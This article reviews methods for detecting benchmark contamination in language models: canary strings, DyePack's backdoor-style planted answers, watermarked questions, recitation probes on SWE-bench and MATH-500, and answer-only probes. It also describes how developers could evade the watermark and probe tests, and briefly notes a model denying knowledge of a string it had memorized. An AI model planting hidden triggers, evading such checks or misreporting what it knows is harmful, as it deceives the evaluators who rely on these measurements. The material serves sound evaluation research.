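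The true code's rank also depended on when its record appeared in training and on the other planted records. With training steps of constant size, eight appearances near the start typically left the code at about 780th place, while eight near the end put it first. Records that appeared four times went from about 970th place to first when the researchers trained the model on other records that appeared more often. These results come from fine-tuning, and the numbers may be quite different for the web text in a model's initial training, where most public canaries would appear. They show that a model can be trained on a string dozens of times and still be unable to recall it.

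A model can also fail to reproduce a string it has memorized because of how the tester asks. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) reports on 20 strings planted in the training data of a small Qwen model. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it sometimes got the last character or two of three strings wrong. Sampling several more answers recovered most or all of the strings. A model may also deny knowing the string or refuse to give it, as Llama 3.1 405B at first seemed to. One failed prompt is therefore very weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated, and repeated failures are only somewhat stronger evidence.

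### The dispute over filtering

Gemini 3 Pro can reproduce the canary string because Google does not filter its training data by canary, as Dave Orr, an AI product manager there, has confirmed. Google searches the data for the benchmark questions instead, so a document that contains the string but no questions can stay in. Gemini could probably reproduce the string even if this filter worked perfectly. Claude Opus 4.5 can also reproduce it, which is harder to explain because Anthropic's public statements strongly imply that canary filtering is one step in its pipeline. If so, at least one document with the string probably got through.

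*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* argues that Google's approach leaves too much benchmark material in the training data. A developer can match questions only from benchmarks it has thought to exclude. Matching may also miss a blog post in which a model reasons through benchmark problems, or a discussion in which ornithologists debate the answer to a benchmark question about hummingbirds. If such documents carry the string, a canary filter removes them with almost no effort.

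Orr replied that Google's method is the stronger of the two for keeping benchmark data out of training, because it looks for the text of the questions. It should therefore catch both the model's reasoning and the hummingbird discussion, whether or not anyone included the string. He said that the method is surely imperfect, that he could speak only for Gemini, and that he would use both methods himself. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also favours both in *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*. He would consider dropping every document with the string, since such a document might hold relevant material even if it isn't an exact copy.

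Orr is right that matching questions covers far more than filtering by canary. A canary filter can't catch MMLU or MATH, which have no canary, or copies of other benchmarks that have lost theirs. But his reply does not fully answer the essay's objection. A discussion can give away an answer without quoting the question closely enough for a filter to catch it, and no list of benchmarks is complete. Using both filters takes little more effort than using one. The main loss would be harmless writing about AI evaluation, which is a tiny part of the web.

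A canary filter would also make the string more useful to outsiders. If a developer is known to remove every document containing the string, a model that reproduces it reveals a fault in the filtering. Reproduction is expected when a developer ignores the string, as Google does, so it is very weak evidence about whether the model was trained on the test items.

### Planted answers

A canary string does not affect how a model answers a benchmark's questions. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead puts the marker in the answers, using a technique from backdoor attacks, which train a hidden behavior into a model.

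Before release, the benchmark's makers choose several short phrases, such as "Go with your gut feeling", and assign each one an answer letter at random. They add each phrase to a different group of questions and publish its letter as the correct answer to every question in the group, even when that letter is wrong. A model that trains on these questions tends to learn the link between the phrase and the letter. To test a model, the makers ask it the planted questions, find its most frequent answer for each phrase, and count how many of those answers match the assigned letters. The test requires only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models.

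If each question has ten options, an unexposed model has a 1 in 10 chance of matching the letter for any one phrase. With eight phrases, the chance that it matches all of them is

(1/10)⁸ = 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million.

The calculation assumes that the makers drew each letter independently, with all ten equally likely. The model's answers need not be random or independent. Even a model that always chooses A when unsure has only a 1 in 10 chance of matching each letter, because the letters were drawn at random. If the makers had drawn one letter and used it for all eight phrases, the same model would have had a 1 in 10 chance of matching all eight.

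Fewer matches are much weaker evidence. An unexposed model has a 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ probability of matching at least seven of the eight, but a 57% probability of matching at least one. The calculation also assumes that the model does not look up the published letters during the test, so the makers should run the test without tools.

To test the method, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned five open models of seven or eight billion parameters on the altered test sets for a single pass. On a subset of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, four of the exposed models matched all eight letters and the fifth matched seven. No unexposed model matched more than one. The method also worked on questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks.

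For open-ended requests, the researchers replaced letters with set opening phrases. This was less reliable for Llama 2, which matched only four of eight. The paper reports a 5.02% chance of that happening without exposure, but its own formula gives 0.502%.

These conditions were favourable because the models trained on little besides the benchmark. When the researchers mixed about 1,500 MMLU-Pro items with 5,200 from BIG-Bench Hard, exposed models matched between five and eight letters, which is still strong evidence. The researchers lacked the computing power to test a training set of billions of tokens, so the paper's claim that the method detects exposure during initial training is untested.

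A match on all eight letters would be excellent evidence that a model learned from the planted items, but it would be a poor measure of how much the model's score is inflated. Each phrase appears in many questions with the same answer, which makes it easier to learn than the separate answers to ordinary questions. After training on the version with eight phrases, for example, Llama 3.1 gave the planted answer to 86% of the planted questions, while its accuracy on the ordinary questions rose from 50% to 60%.

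### What planted answers cost an honest benchmark

In the experiments, a tenth of the items were planted, with a random letter marked as the answer. If a benchmark with ten options per question published all its answers as one key, a model that got every question right would score only about 91% against that key, because the random letter would be correct for only about one in ten planted items. A model that had seen the key could score higher by repeating the planted answers.

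The benchmark's makers can avoid this by leaving the planted items out of the official score, and they can add these items without replacing real ones. But anyone else who runs the benchmark needs to know which items to leave out, and a public list would let developers remove them before training. Careful users may report the planted wrong answers as mistakes. The extra phrases could also have side effects. For example, an instruction to go with one's gut might lead a model to reason less.

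Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that developers may be able to defend against backdoors and that benchmark makers must plant the items before release. The method would also miss a paraphrase that drops the phrase but keeps the substance of a real question.

Benchmark makers could also publish deliberately random or wrong answers, without any special phrase, and keep the true answers for official scoring. A model that memorized the published answers would then usually lose marks. But the signal from any one question would be weak, because a capable model might work out the right answer and ignore the wrong one it had seen. In Singh's experiment, even heavy exposure to arbitrary answers also left little usable memory.

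Many questions together could still give a clear result. Suppose a benchmark publishes independently drawn random answers to 500 questions with ten options each. An unexposed model should match about 50 of them. A model that matched 75 would be only five percentage points above chance, but an unexposed model has less than a one in a thousand chance of matching that many. If the makers exclude the true answer from the draw, an unexposed model's chance of matching each published answer can be as high as 1 in 9. Its chance of matching all eight answers in a set of eight is then at most about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸, instead of 10⁻⁸.

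If the published answers are wrong, only the benchmark's makers can grade the test. Researchers would have to send their models' answers to the makers and trust them to keep the true key private. The wrong answers could also mislead people who use the questions to study.

### Watermarked questions

A benchmark's questions can be reworded to carry a marker without changing the correct answers. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, had a language model rephrase each question while favouring certain words. For each new token, a secret key and the two preceding tokens determine which random half of the vocabulary is "green", and the software makes green tokens more likely. In one rephrased science question, 73% of the tokens were green, compared with about 50% in ordinary text, but a reader would notice nothing unusual.

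A model that trains on these questions becomes slightly more likely to predict green tokens. To detect this, a tester feeds the questions to the model and records the token it ranks as most likely at each position. The tester then counts the green predictions, including each combination of context and prediction only once. In one heavily exposed model, only 53% of predictions were green, but over about 47,000 predictions the probability of such an excess by chance was around 10⁻³⁹.

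Sander and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens, adding the watermarked benchmarks 0, 4, 8 or 16 times. This let them compare the strength of the signal with the rise in scores. The table gives the score gain in percentage points and the p-value, which is the probability of a green count at least this high if the watermark had not influenced the model.

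| Times added | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 5,000 MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +4.3, p ≈ 10⁻³ | +3.1, p ≈ 0.06 | +5.1, p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8 | +9.5, p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶ | +9.9, p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵ | +10.2, p < 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | +18.2, p < 10⁻¹² | +24.9, p < 10⁻¹² | +23.5, p < 10⁻¹² |

The signal was stronger when gains were larger and when benchmarks had more text. On the MMLU questions, models of three sizes that had gained about six points all had p-values of around 10⁻⁵. The signal comes closer to measuring inflation than a canary string can, although its relation to gains would need checking for each benchmark and for much larger models. Sander and colleagues mistakenly describe the p-value as a limit on the probability that the model is clean, but that probability also depends on how likely exposure was to begin with.

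A weaker watermark may leave too little to detect. *STAMP Your Content* (2025), which proposes a rival method, tested Sander's approach with a moderate watermark and four copies of each item among two billion tokens. It reports p-values of 0.61 and 0.13 for Sander's test, both too high to support a claim of contamination, while its own method detected the exposure.

Watermarks are little help to someone who has only a transcript. The tester needs the model's predictions for the words of the question, and a transcript contains only what the model wrote in response. Anyone can get these predictions from an open model, but for most commercial models the developer would have to run the test. The test also loses power if the model divides text into tokens differently from the model that rephrased the questions.

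Watermarking a benchmark by rephrasing its questions can make some of them worse. Models kept the same ranking on the rephrased version of ARC-Easy, but some questions elsewhere stopped making sense, including one about force and acceleration that a larger rephrasing model handled correctly. On the MMLU questions, one small Llama model's score rose from 38% to 42% after rephrasing, even without a watermark, so scores on the old and new versions are not strictly comparable. Mathematics and code are even harder to watermark because they leave little freedom in the choice of words.

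A developer can evade the test by rephrasing the questions again. A developer may also evade it by accident, because fine-tuning often trains a model to predict only the answers, so the model never learns to imitate the watermarked wording of the questions.

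## Prompting models to recite benchmark items

Most benchmarks contain no planted marker. Testers can still check what a model remembers of them by asking it for their text, a practice known as elicitation. This doesn't depend on a chance remark in a transcript, but the tester's prompt may give away part of the answer.

### Completing an item from its opening words

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) described an early version of the method in *Time Travel in LLMs*. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the name of a dataset, the part of it an item came from (such as the training or test set), the item's opening words and its label if it had one. They then asked the model to finish the item exactly as it appeared in the dataset. They tried ten items from each of 14 parts of seven datasets, and counted one exact copy or two near copies as evidence that the model had trained on that part. This rule flagged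 GPT-4 as having trained on test material from three datasets.

As a check, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on items from three datasets, and it then reproduced at least one item from each. They also report that their best method was right in 27 of 28 cases, meaning that GPT-4, acting as judge, agreed with two human experts who applied the same rule. This agreement shows that GPT-4 can recognize a copy, but not that the rule correctly identifies what a model trained on.

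One of Golchin and Surdeanu's exact matches comes from WNLI, a dataset in which a model must say whether a second sentence follows from a first one with an ambiguous pronoun. In this item, a dog chases a cat up a tree, and "It waited at the top." When the prompt named the dataset, GPT-4 produced the correct second sentence, "The cat waited at the top." Without the name, it wrote a longer sentence about the cat being at the top of the tree. They argue that only contamination can explain an improvement of this kind. But WNLI makes its second sentences by replacing the pronoun with a noun, so a model that knew this convention could have completed an item it had never seen. Naming the dataset may have led GPT-4 to follow the format rather than recall the item.

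### OpenAI's automated probe

For its February 2026 analysis of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to draw details of the task from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It could change the standing instructions, the user's message and the prefill (opening words that the tester writes for the model's reply), and adapt its approach after each answer.

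After every turn, a judge model noted how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". Another judge checked that GPT-5 had not leaked too much in each strong case, since it had the gold patch and could slip parts of it into its questions. OpenAI does not say how much hinting this judge allowed. Finally, people reviewed the strong cases that appear in the post.

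The post gives one example for each model and no success rates. With 500 tasks and 15 turns each, GPT-5 could make up to 7,500 attempts per model, so one success shows only that the model memorized something. OpenAI likewise concludes only that every model it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions. The post reports no run on tasks too new for the models to have seen, which would have shown how often the judges wrongly label a good guess as strong contamination.

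### What the published examples show

The example for GPT-5.2 is django-11451, a complaint that Django's login code queries the database even when it has no username. The prompt gave the identifier and quoted most of the task's title, including the words "when username is None". GPT-5.2 supplied the rest of the title, `ModelBackend.authenticate()`, and wrote a patch containing the key line of the real patch, `if username is None or password is None`, followed by a return.

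GPT-5.2 put the new check in the wrong place, although OpenAI calls its answer the exact gold patch. Some Django sites identify users by a field other than the username, such as an email address. On those sites, the function starts with no username, and its first two lines fetch the value from the other field. The gold patch puts the check after those lines, but GPT-5.2 put it before them, so the function would return before fetching the email address and users would be unable to log in. The model had described its patch as "approximate, from memory".

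A programmer who knew Django could work out much of this answer from the hint, including the function and the early return. The password check is better evidence of memory because the hint doesn't mention it, although a careful programmer might add it anyway. Even if GPT-5.2 recalled the line, it could have learned it from later Django releases, as with `edit_only`.

Claude's example, astropy-13236, is about code in the astronomy library Astropy that automatically converts one type of table data into another. The prompt described the task as stopping this conversion. Claude had to give the file and function, the comment above the relevant condition, and the code beneath it that the developers had changed. Claude gave the correct location and quoted the comment and four lines of code word for word.

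OpenAI says that Claude recalled the change the developers introduced, but the gold patch deletes all of the lines Claude recited. They are the code from before the repair, which is in Astropy's public source and which the model is given in a scored run anyway. Claude's answer revealed only one thing about the repair, that the block should be deleted, and the prompt had already implied this. Claude's memory might still save it some searching, since it knew where to look.

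Gemini had much less help in the django-11099 recitation mentioned earlier. The prompt supplied only the identifier, and the prefill was a general remark about precision. Gemini's reply included both corrected patterns and described the right bug, in which the username rules allow a trailing line break. Its title for the task was close but not exact. It also gave the correct starting lines of the two changed blocks, 7 and 17. Those line numbers could have come from a copy of the file, but the connection between the number 11099 and this bug could not.

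Gemini's training data therefore almost certainly included the number together with the change. That doesn't establish that the data included SWE-bench, because the benchmark takes its numbers from GitHub, where 11099 is the number of the original Django pull request. A better test would be to ask the model for something that exists only in the benchmark's files, such as which tests SWE-bench places in each of its two groups. None of the published examples includes this kind of detail.

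### How much models can recite

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) followed up OpenAI's probe using human questioners, and did report rates. Experts split each SWE-bench Verified description into pieces, ordered from general to specific, and revealed them round by round. The model started with the identifier and a few pieces, and had no access to the code. After each round, the experts checked whether the model's reply contained task-specific details they had not yet revealed.

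For every model they tested, Chen and colleagues found clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of tasks. On more than 18%, the model recalled part of the patch, the changed lines or details of the tests. The 65% figure is hard to interpret because it includes cases where the model only named an affected file or function, which a model that knows Django can often infer from a bug report. The 18% figure is stronger evidence, but some fixes are short enough to guess when most of the description is visible. Asking the same questions about the 110 newer tasks used elsewhere in the study would have shown how much a model can infer about a task it hasn't seen.

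Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, asked models for code instead of descriptions. In one test, they gave the model the lines just before each block that the gold patch changed and asked it to continue. OpenAI's o3-mini reproduced at least one repaired block exactly on 11.7% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, the lowest share of any model tested, and Claude 4 Opus did so on 31.6%, the highest. A block can be very short, and this test also lacked a comparison with newer tasks.

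Their other recitation test did include comparisons, which help separate memory of the benchmark from memory of the repositories. The researchers removed the functions that the gold patch had changed and asked the model to write them from the issue, the function names and the rest of the file. They then measured how many of the five-token sequences in the model's version also appeared in the repaired function. The results for Claude 4 Opus were:

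| Source of the tasks | Overlap with the repaired function |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 34.9% |
| Other tasks from the original SWE-bench | 28.7% |
| Newer issues from the same repositories | 18.2% |
| Popular repositories outside SWE-bench | 13.9% |

General familiarity with the repositories doesn't explain the gap between older and newer issues, since both come from the same projects. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models memorized the benchmark's particular solutions. That is plausible, but older code has also had longer to spread through forks, tutorials and later releases, so a model could have seen it more often without seeing SWE-bench. This objection applies less to the gap between SWE-bench Verified and the rest of SWE-bench. That gap is smaller, though, and the experts who selected the Verified tasks favoured clear descriptions, which may make the functions easier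 to reconstruct.

### Weaker signs on SWE-bench Pro

On SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder signs of memorization, and no model produced a complete, verbatim gold patch. OpenAI again gave no rates, so the size of the difference is unknown.

The result fits lower exposure, but it may partly reflect the difference in tasks. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks, and a long patch is harder to recite in full than the two changed lines of django-11099. A model could remember a long patch's central idea, or an arbitrary name that the tests require, without being able to reproduce the whole patch. A fairer comparison would match patches by length and count the recalled details that the prompt did not supply.

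OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro partly because of this result. It later withdrew the recommendation without announcing any new evidence of recitation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to July 8, 2026.

### Unfinished questions and Qwen2.5

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-controlled recitation study. It tested Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba released in 2024, on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The researchers gave the models the first 80%, 60% or 40% of each question and let them continue. In the main test, the prompt contained only this opening, so it could not leak the rest of the question.

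One prompt read "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B continued with the exact words of the original problem, which is about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Nothing in the prompt suggests 2²⁴. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of similar size, produced a different question.

The researchers repeated the test on other competition problems, including some that appeared after Qwen2.5. The table shows how often each model completed the questions exactly.

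| Model and benchmark | First 80% given | First 60% given | First 40% given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 65.8% | 54.6% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.2% | 21.2% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 17.8% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 56.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |

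The last fifth of a question is sometimes easy to guess, as the results on the new questions show. But with 40% of the text missing, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than half of MATH-500 and none of the 130 new questions. The two AIME competitions have the same style and are only a year apart, so familiarity with the style is unlikely to explain the difference in the model's results, although each competition has just 30 questions. These results are strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had trained on many of the MATH-500 questions. They don't show whether those questions came from the benchmark's files or from other copies.

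Wu and colleagues also checked how often the continuation contained the right answer. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the right answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 72.2% given the full question. The researchers contrast this with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, but that model answered only 1.6% of the full questions correctly, so the test had little chance of revealing any memorization. The version of Llama trained as an assistant is a better comparison because it answered 43.6% of the full questions correctly, and it got 15.0% right from the first 60%. Qwen's advantage remains large but is smaller than the 2.4% figure suggests.

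### Why random rewards seemed to teach mathematics

The study changed how researchers interpreted a puzzling result in reinforcement learning. In the usual method, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Random rewards should teach the model nothing about mathematics. Yet in a 2025 experiment by Shao and colleagues, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Shao and colleagues suggested that the training had brought out useful habits the model already had, such as reasoning by writing code.

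Wu and colleagues proposed that random rewards had improved Qwen's scores by bringing out remembered answers. If the gains came from Qwen's mathematical ability instead, they argued, random rewards should also help on problems it could not have seen. To test this, they generated arithmetic expressions at random and trained the model on sets with five or ten steps of calculation. Correct rewards steadily improved performance. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

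Their explanation depends on a safeguard called clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 stops receiving upward pushes once it passes 0.6. A token that starts at 0.85 would have a ceiling of 1.02, which is higher than any probability can be, so clipping never stops it from rising. Even random rewards could therefore reinforce tokens that are already very likely. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen gave high probabilities to the numbers in its MATH-500 answers before this training, as expected if it had memorized them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops a similar hypothesis that such training shifts Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

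However, the arithmetic experiment does not isolate the effect of contamination. Long calculations with decimal answers differ from competition problems in much more than novelty, so random rewards might fail on them for other reasons. It is more relevant that most of the gains reportedly disappeared on AIME 2025, because its problems resemble the older ones.

A change of format may account for much of the original gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on MATH-500 with the bare question, but only 50.6% with the question in the model's official chat format. This 21.6-point difference is about the size of the gain from random rewards. Wu and colleagues observe that training mostly returned the model to the level it could already reach without the chat format. They see this as a sign of recall, but a model could also recover its ordinary problem-solving ability by learning to handle the format.

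Later experiments also suggest that contamination is not the whole explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues found gains from random rewards in Llama and in QwQ, another Alibaba model, as well as in Qwen-Math. They calculated that the clipping effect is too small to provide a useful training signal. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) removed the problems from training. The open model OLMo-2 received an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens and a random reward. Its accuracy on separate test problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The training text contained no question that could have prompted recall, although the model might still have remembered some of the test problems.

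*Checking the Checkers* calls the dispute unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Wu and colleagues did establish that a rise in Qwen2.5's MATH-500 score cannot show that the model learned to reason better. Anyone who makes that claim needs to test on new problems, and preferably on a second family of models.

### From recitation to an ordinary scored run

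Recitation can show that a model stores part of an item and can retrieve it with the right prompt. A scored run doesn't ask the model to recite, but the full question may still trigger the memory. Recitation alone does not show that the memory helps the model solve the task. OpenAI says models that saw the problems in training are more likely to succeed because they have information missing from the descriptions. GPT-5.2's knowledge of `edit_only` is consistent with this, but OpenAI does not report whether models pass more often on the tasks they can recite.

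A model would probably do better on the tasks it can recite even if memory played no part, because short, simple repairs are easier both to recite and to write. But if it outperformed a similarly capable model that cannot recite those tasks, and its advantage appeared mainly on them, memory would be the likely cause.

A remembered solution can also fail. GPT-5.2's misplaced line would break logins by email, so the patch would fail any test of such a login. *E2E-SWE* (2026) found something similar in ordinary runs of a benchmark that asks models to build whole programs. On 24 to 30 tasks, more than half of the 12-token sequences in code by Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 also appeared in the original project. Even this much overlap was far from a guarantee that the program would pass.

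Chen, Yang and colleagues tested the effect on scores by disguising the repositories without changing how the programs behaved. They reworded the bug reports, reordered and rewrote parts of the code, and consistently renamed files and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. Together, these changes lowered three models' pass rates on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points. The pass rate of a fourth model, tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, fell by 14.4 points.

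Rewording the bug reports did not change two models' scores and lowered the third's by 2.0 points, while renaming alone lowered each model's score by at least 6.0 points. The models therefore seem to have gained little from remembering the exact task descriptions, which recitation probes often test for. The larger drop from renaming seems to come from familiarity with the repositories, although misleading new names might make any code harder to follow. As a check, the researchers disguised the 110 newer tasks, and GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.27% of them both before and after. That is only 19 tasks, so a drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been just four or five tasks.

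A model's failure to recite benchmark items is also weak evidence that its score is free of contamination. Wu and colleagues gave two versions of a later Alibaba model, Qwen3-14B, the first 60% of the same MATH-500 questions. The base version completed 43.6% of the questions exactly. The other version, which was built from the base version by training it further as an assistant, had the same exposure to the benchmark but completed only 7.4%. Both versions scored 74.0% when given the full questions.

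## Tests that withhold the reasoning or part of the question

A tester can check for contamination by asking a model to solve a benchmark item without something that a solver who hasn't seen the answer would need, such as room to reason, the code that contains the bug, or the picture the question is about. A model that still succeeds may remember the answer, or it may just be good at guessing. To find out which, the tester removes the same thing from similar items that the model cannot have seen. If the model does much better on the benchmark items, memory is the likely reason, provided that the two sets are equally easy to guess. Most doubts about these tests concern that condition.

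### The Zero-CoT Probe

The AIME transcript looked suspicious only because the steps Claude happened to write did not lead to its answer. The Zero-CoT Probe, which *The Illusion of Reasoning* introduces, leaves less to chance by stopping the model from writing any steps at all. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought.)

With an open model, the testers write the start of the reply, up to the final answer, so the model can only fill in that answer. With a commercial model, they have to rely on an instruction to give only the answer. GPT-5.1 followed this instruction on every GSM8K question and on about 99% of MATH-500 questions. GPT-4o followed it on every GSM8K question and on 93% to 94% of the others.

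For comparison, a language model rewrites each question with new names, a new setting and new numbers of similar size, but keeps the calculation the same. In one GSM8K question, Jack has six books in a stack 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, and the average book has 160 pages, which is the answer. In the rewritten version, Emily has five notebooks in a 15-inch stack, with 90 pages to the inch, and the answer is 270. The testers keep a new question only if two other models approve both the question and its answer. Human raters checked 200 of these questions, found 198 correct and judged 187 as hard as the originals.

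The model then answers both sets without reasoning, and the testers compare its accuracy on the two. With open models, they can also compare the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. This second comparison is more sensitive because it can detect a memory too weak to make the correct answer the model's first choice.

The researchers first tried the probe on two mathematics models whose developers had disclosed training on the practice questions of GSM8K and MATH. They also used it to test both models on GSM1K, a set of GSM8K-style questions that appeared after the models' training data ended. The table shows accuracy without written reasoning.

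| Model and questions | Original | Reworded, same numbers | Rewritten, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K | 16.0% | not tested | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K | 23.3% | not tested | 22.2% |

The models did better on questions they had trained on, and they kept much of that advantage when the questions were reworded. Most recitation probes fail on reworded questions. Automatically chosen numbers might make the mental arithmetic harder than numbers a human author picked, which would produce a gap even if the model had memorized nothing. The GSM1K rows are the most relevant to this concern, and there new numbers made almost no difference.

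### What Contamination Confidence measures

The researchers turn each gap into a score called Contamination Confidence. They first calculate a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the model had no real advantage on the original questions. From this they derive B, an upper limit on how strongly the result can favour contamination over no contamination:

B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p) if p is below 1/e (about 0.37), and B = 1 otherwise

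Contamination Confidence = B / (B + 1)

The score runs from 0.5, meaning no evidence, towards 1. A p-value of 0.05 gives a B of about 2.5 and a score of 0.71. The score is the highest probability of contamination that the result could justify for someone who began at 50%, not an estimate of the actual probability. Someone who began at 20% could go no higher than 38%.

The score measures the strength of the evidence for contamination, which grows with the size of the test. The researchers also present it as a measure of how severe the contamination is, but their own results contradict this. In one contaminated model, accuracy was 10 percentage points higher on the original questions whether they used 50 questions or 1,000, yet the score rose from 0.58 to 1.00. The accuracy gap is a better guide to how much the model remembers.

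The researchers had contaminated that model and one other on purpose. They split Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, in half and wrote six paraphrases of every problem in one half. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math on the paraphrases, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. They did the same to Qwen3-8B with questions on science, business and finance. Both models scored close to 1 on the original wording of the paraphrased half, and between 0.50 and 0.64 on the other half.

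A developer who knew about the probe might also train on renumbered questions. The researchers tried this with Qwen3-8B, and the probe still worked. Without reasoning, the model answered 39.2% of the original questions correctly and 28.6% of the rewritten ones, which the researchers had kept private.

### Strong models can answer without written reasoning

A model can do some reasoning without writing it out, so a correct answer without written reasoning may not come from memory. GPT-5.1 could not have memorized the rewritten GSM8K and MATH-500 questions, yet it correctly answered 53.7% and 37.6% of them, respectively, without written reasoning. GPT-4o correctly answered 53.0% and 32.9%.

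The probe allows for this by using only the difference in scores between the two sets. GPT-4o scored 38.0% on the original MATH-500 questions, about five points above its result on the rewritten ones, and its Contamination Confidence was 0.98. These results are good evidence about the benchmark as a whole but very weak evidence about any single question, because GPT-4o was only 1.15 times as likely to answer an original question correctly as a rewritten one.

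The gap will also shrink as models improve. A model that could solve 95% of the rewritten questions without writing out its reasoning could do at most five percentage points better on the originals. Harder benchmarks leave more room for a gap, but Ward and colleagues' measurements of how well models solve problems without written reasoning suggest that school mathematics is already close to being too easy for this test.

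GPT-5.1 showed a gap of only two points on MATH-500, with a score of 0.55, but this doesn't rule out contamination. Qwen2.5-Math, which had completed many MATH-500 questions in Wu and colleagues' recitation test, showed a gap of 1.6 points and scored just 0.52 when the researchers judged it by accuracy alone. When they used its probabilities instead, its scores were above 0.998. Qwen2.5-Math had evidently learned the questions much better than it had learned to jump straight to their answers. A test based only on answers can miss that kind of memorization, and outsiders have only the answers for GPT-5.1.

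When the researchers let Qwen2.5-Math reason normally on the GSM8K practice questions, the gap disappeared. The model scored 95.8% on the originals and 96.2% on the rewritten versions. They conclude that reasoning hides memorization, which is true, but the same figures show that memorization had not measurably raised the score, since the model could solve nearly all the questions anyway. The two deliberately contaminated models did gain from exposure because they started with much lower scores and had more room to improve.

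### Naming the buggy file without seeing the code

A tester can withhold the code on a coding benchmark. Liang and colleagues gave ten models the name of a repository and the text of a bug report, without showing them the code or a list of files, and asked which file needed changing. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of any file in the gold patch.

OpenAI's o3 did best, naming a correct file for 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The table compares this with results on three other sources of bug reports. The last column averages the published results for all ten models.

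| Source of the bug reports | o3 | o3, reports without file paths or imports | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% | 67.0% |
| Other tasks from the original SWE-bench | 69% | 63% | 63.5% |
| Newer issues from the same repositories | 59% | 50% | 50.0% |
| Popular repositories outside SWE-bench | 55% | 47% | 50.4% |

The paper's summary gives 53% as the best result on outside repositories, but its chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus. The difference from SWE-bench Verified is still large.

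Some bug reports reveal which file contains the bug. One SWE-bench Verified report, about a scikit-learn class called `RidgeClassifierCV` rejecting a parameter, includes a short program that imports `linear_model`. Anyone who knows the library would look for the ridge regression file in the `linear_model` folder. About a quarter of the reports, both in SWE-bench Verified and from the outside repositories, contained a path or an import of this kind, so Liang and colleagues repeated the comparison without those reports. Every model did worse on SWE-bench Verified, but o3 scored 23 points higher there than on the outside repositories, up slightly from 21, so explicit mentions don't explain the gap. The filter leaves in class names and error messages, which can also point to a file.

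Popularity is another possible explanation, since a model trained on a lot of text about Django can locate Django's files. The outside repositories help rule this out because they include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which are as well known as most of the projects in SWE-bench. The newer issues come from the same projects as the SWE-bench issues but have later dates.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models remember particular SWE-bench tasks and are also biased towards its 12 repositories. The averages support only the first conclusion. On newer issues, the models did no better in the SWE-bench repositories than in others, so their advantage seems limited to the older tasks. But neither comparison is perfect. SWE-bench Verified draws heavily on Django, and if the newer issues include fewer Django reports, or more from projects with a confusing layout, they would be harder for reasons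 unrelated to memory. A project may also have moved files since the model's training. And, as with recitation, a model could have learned the answer from GitHub instead of the benchmark.

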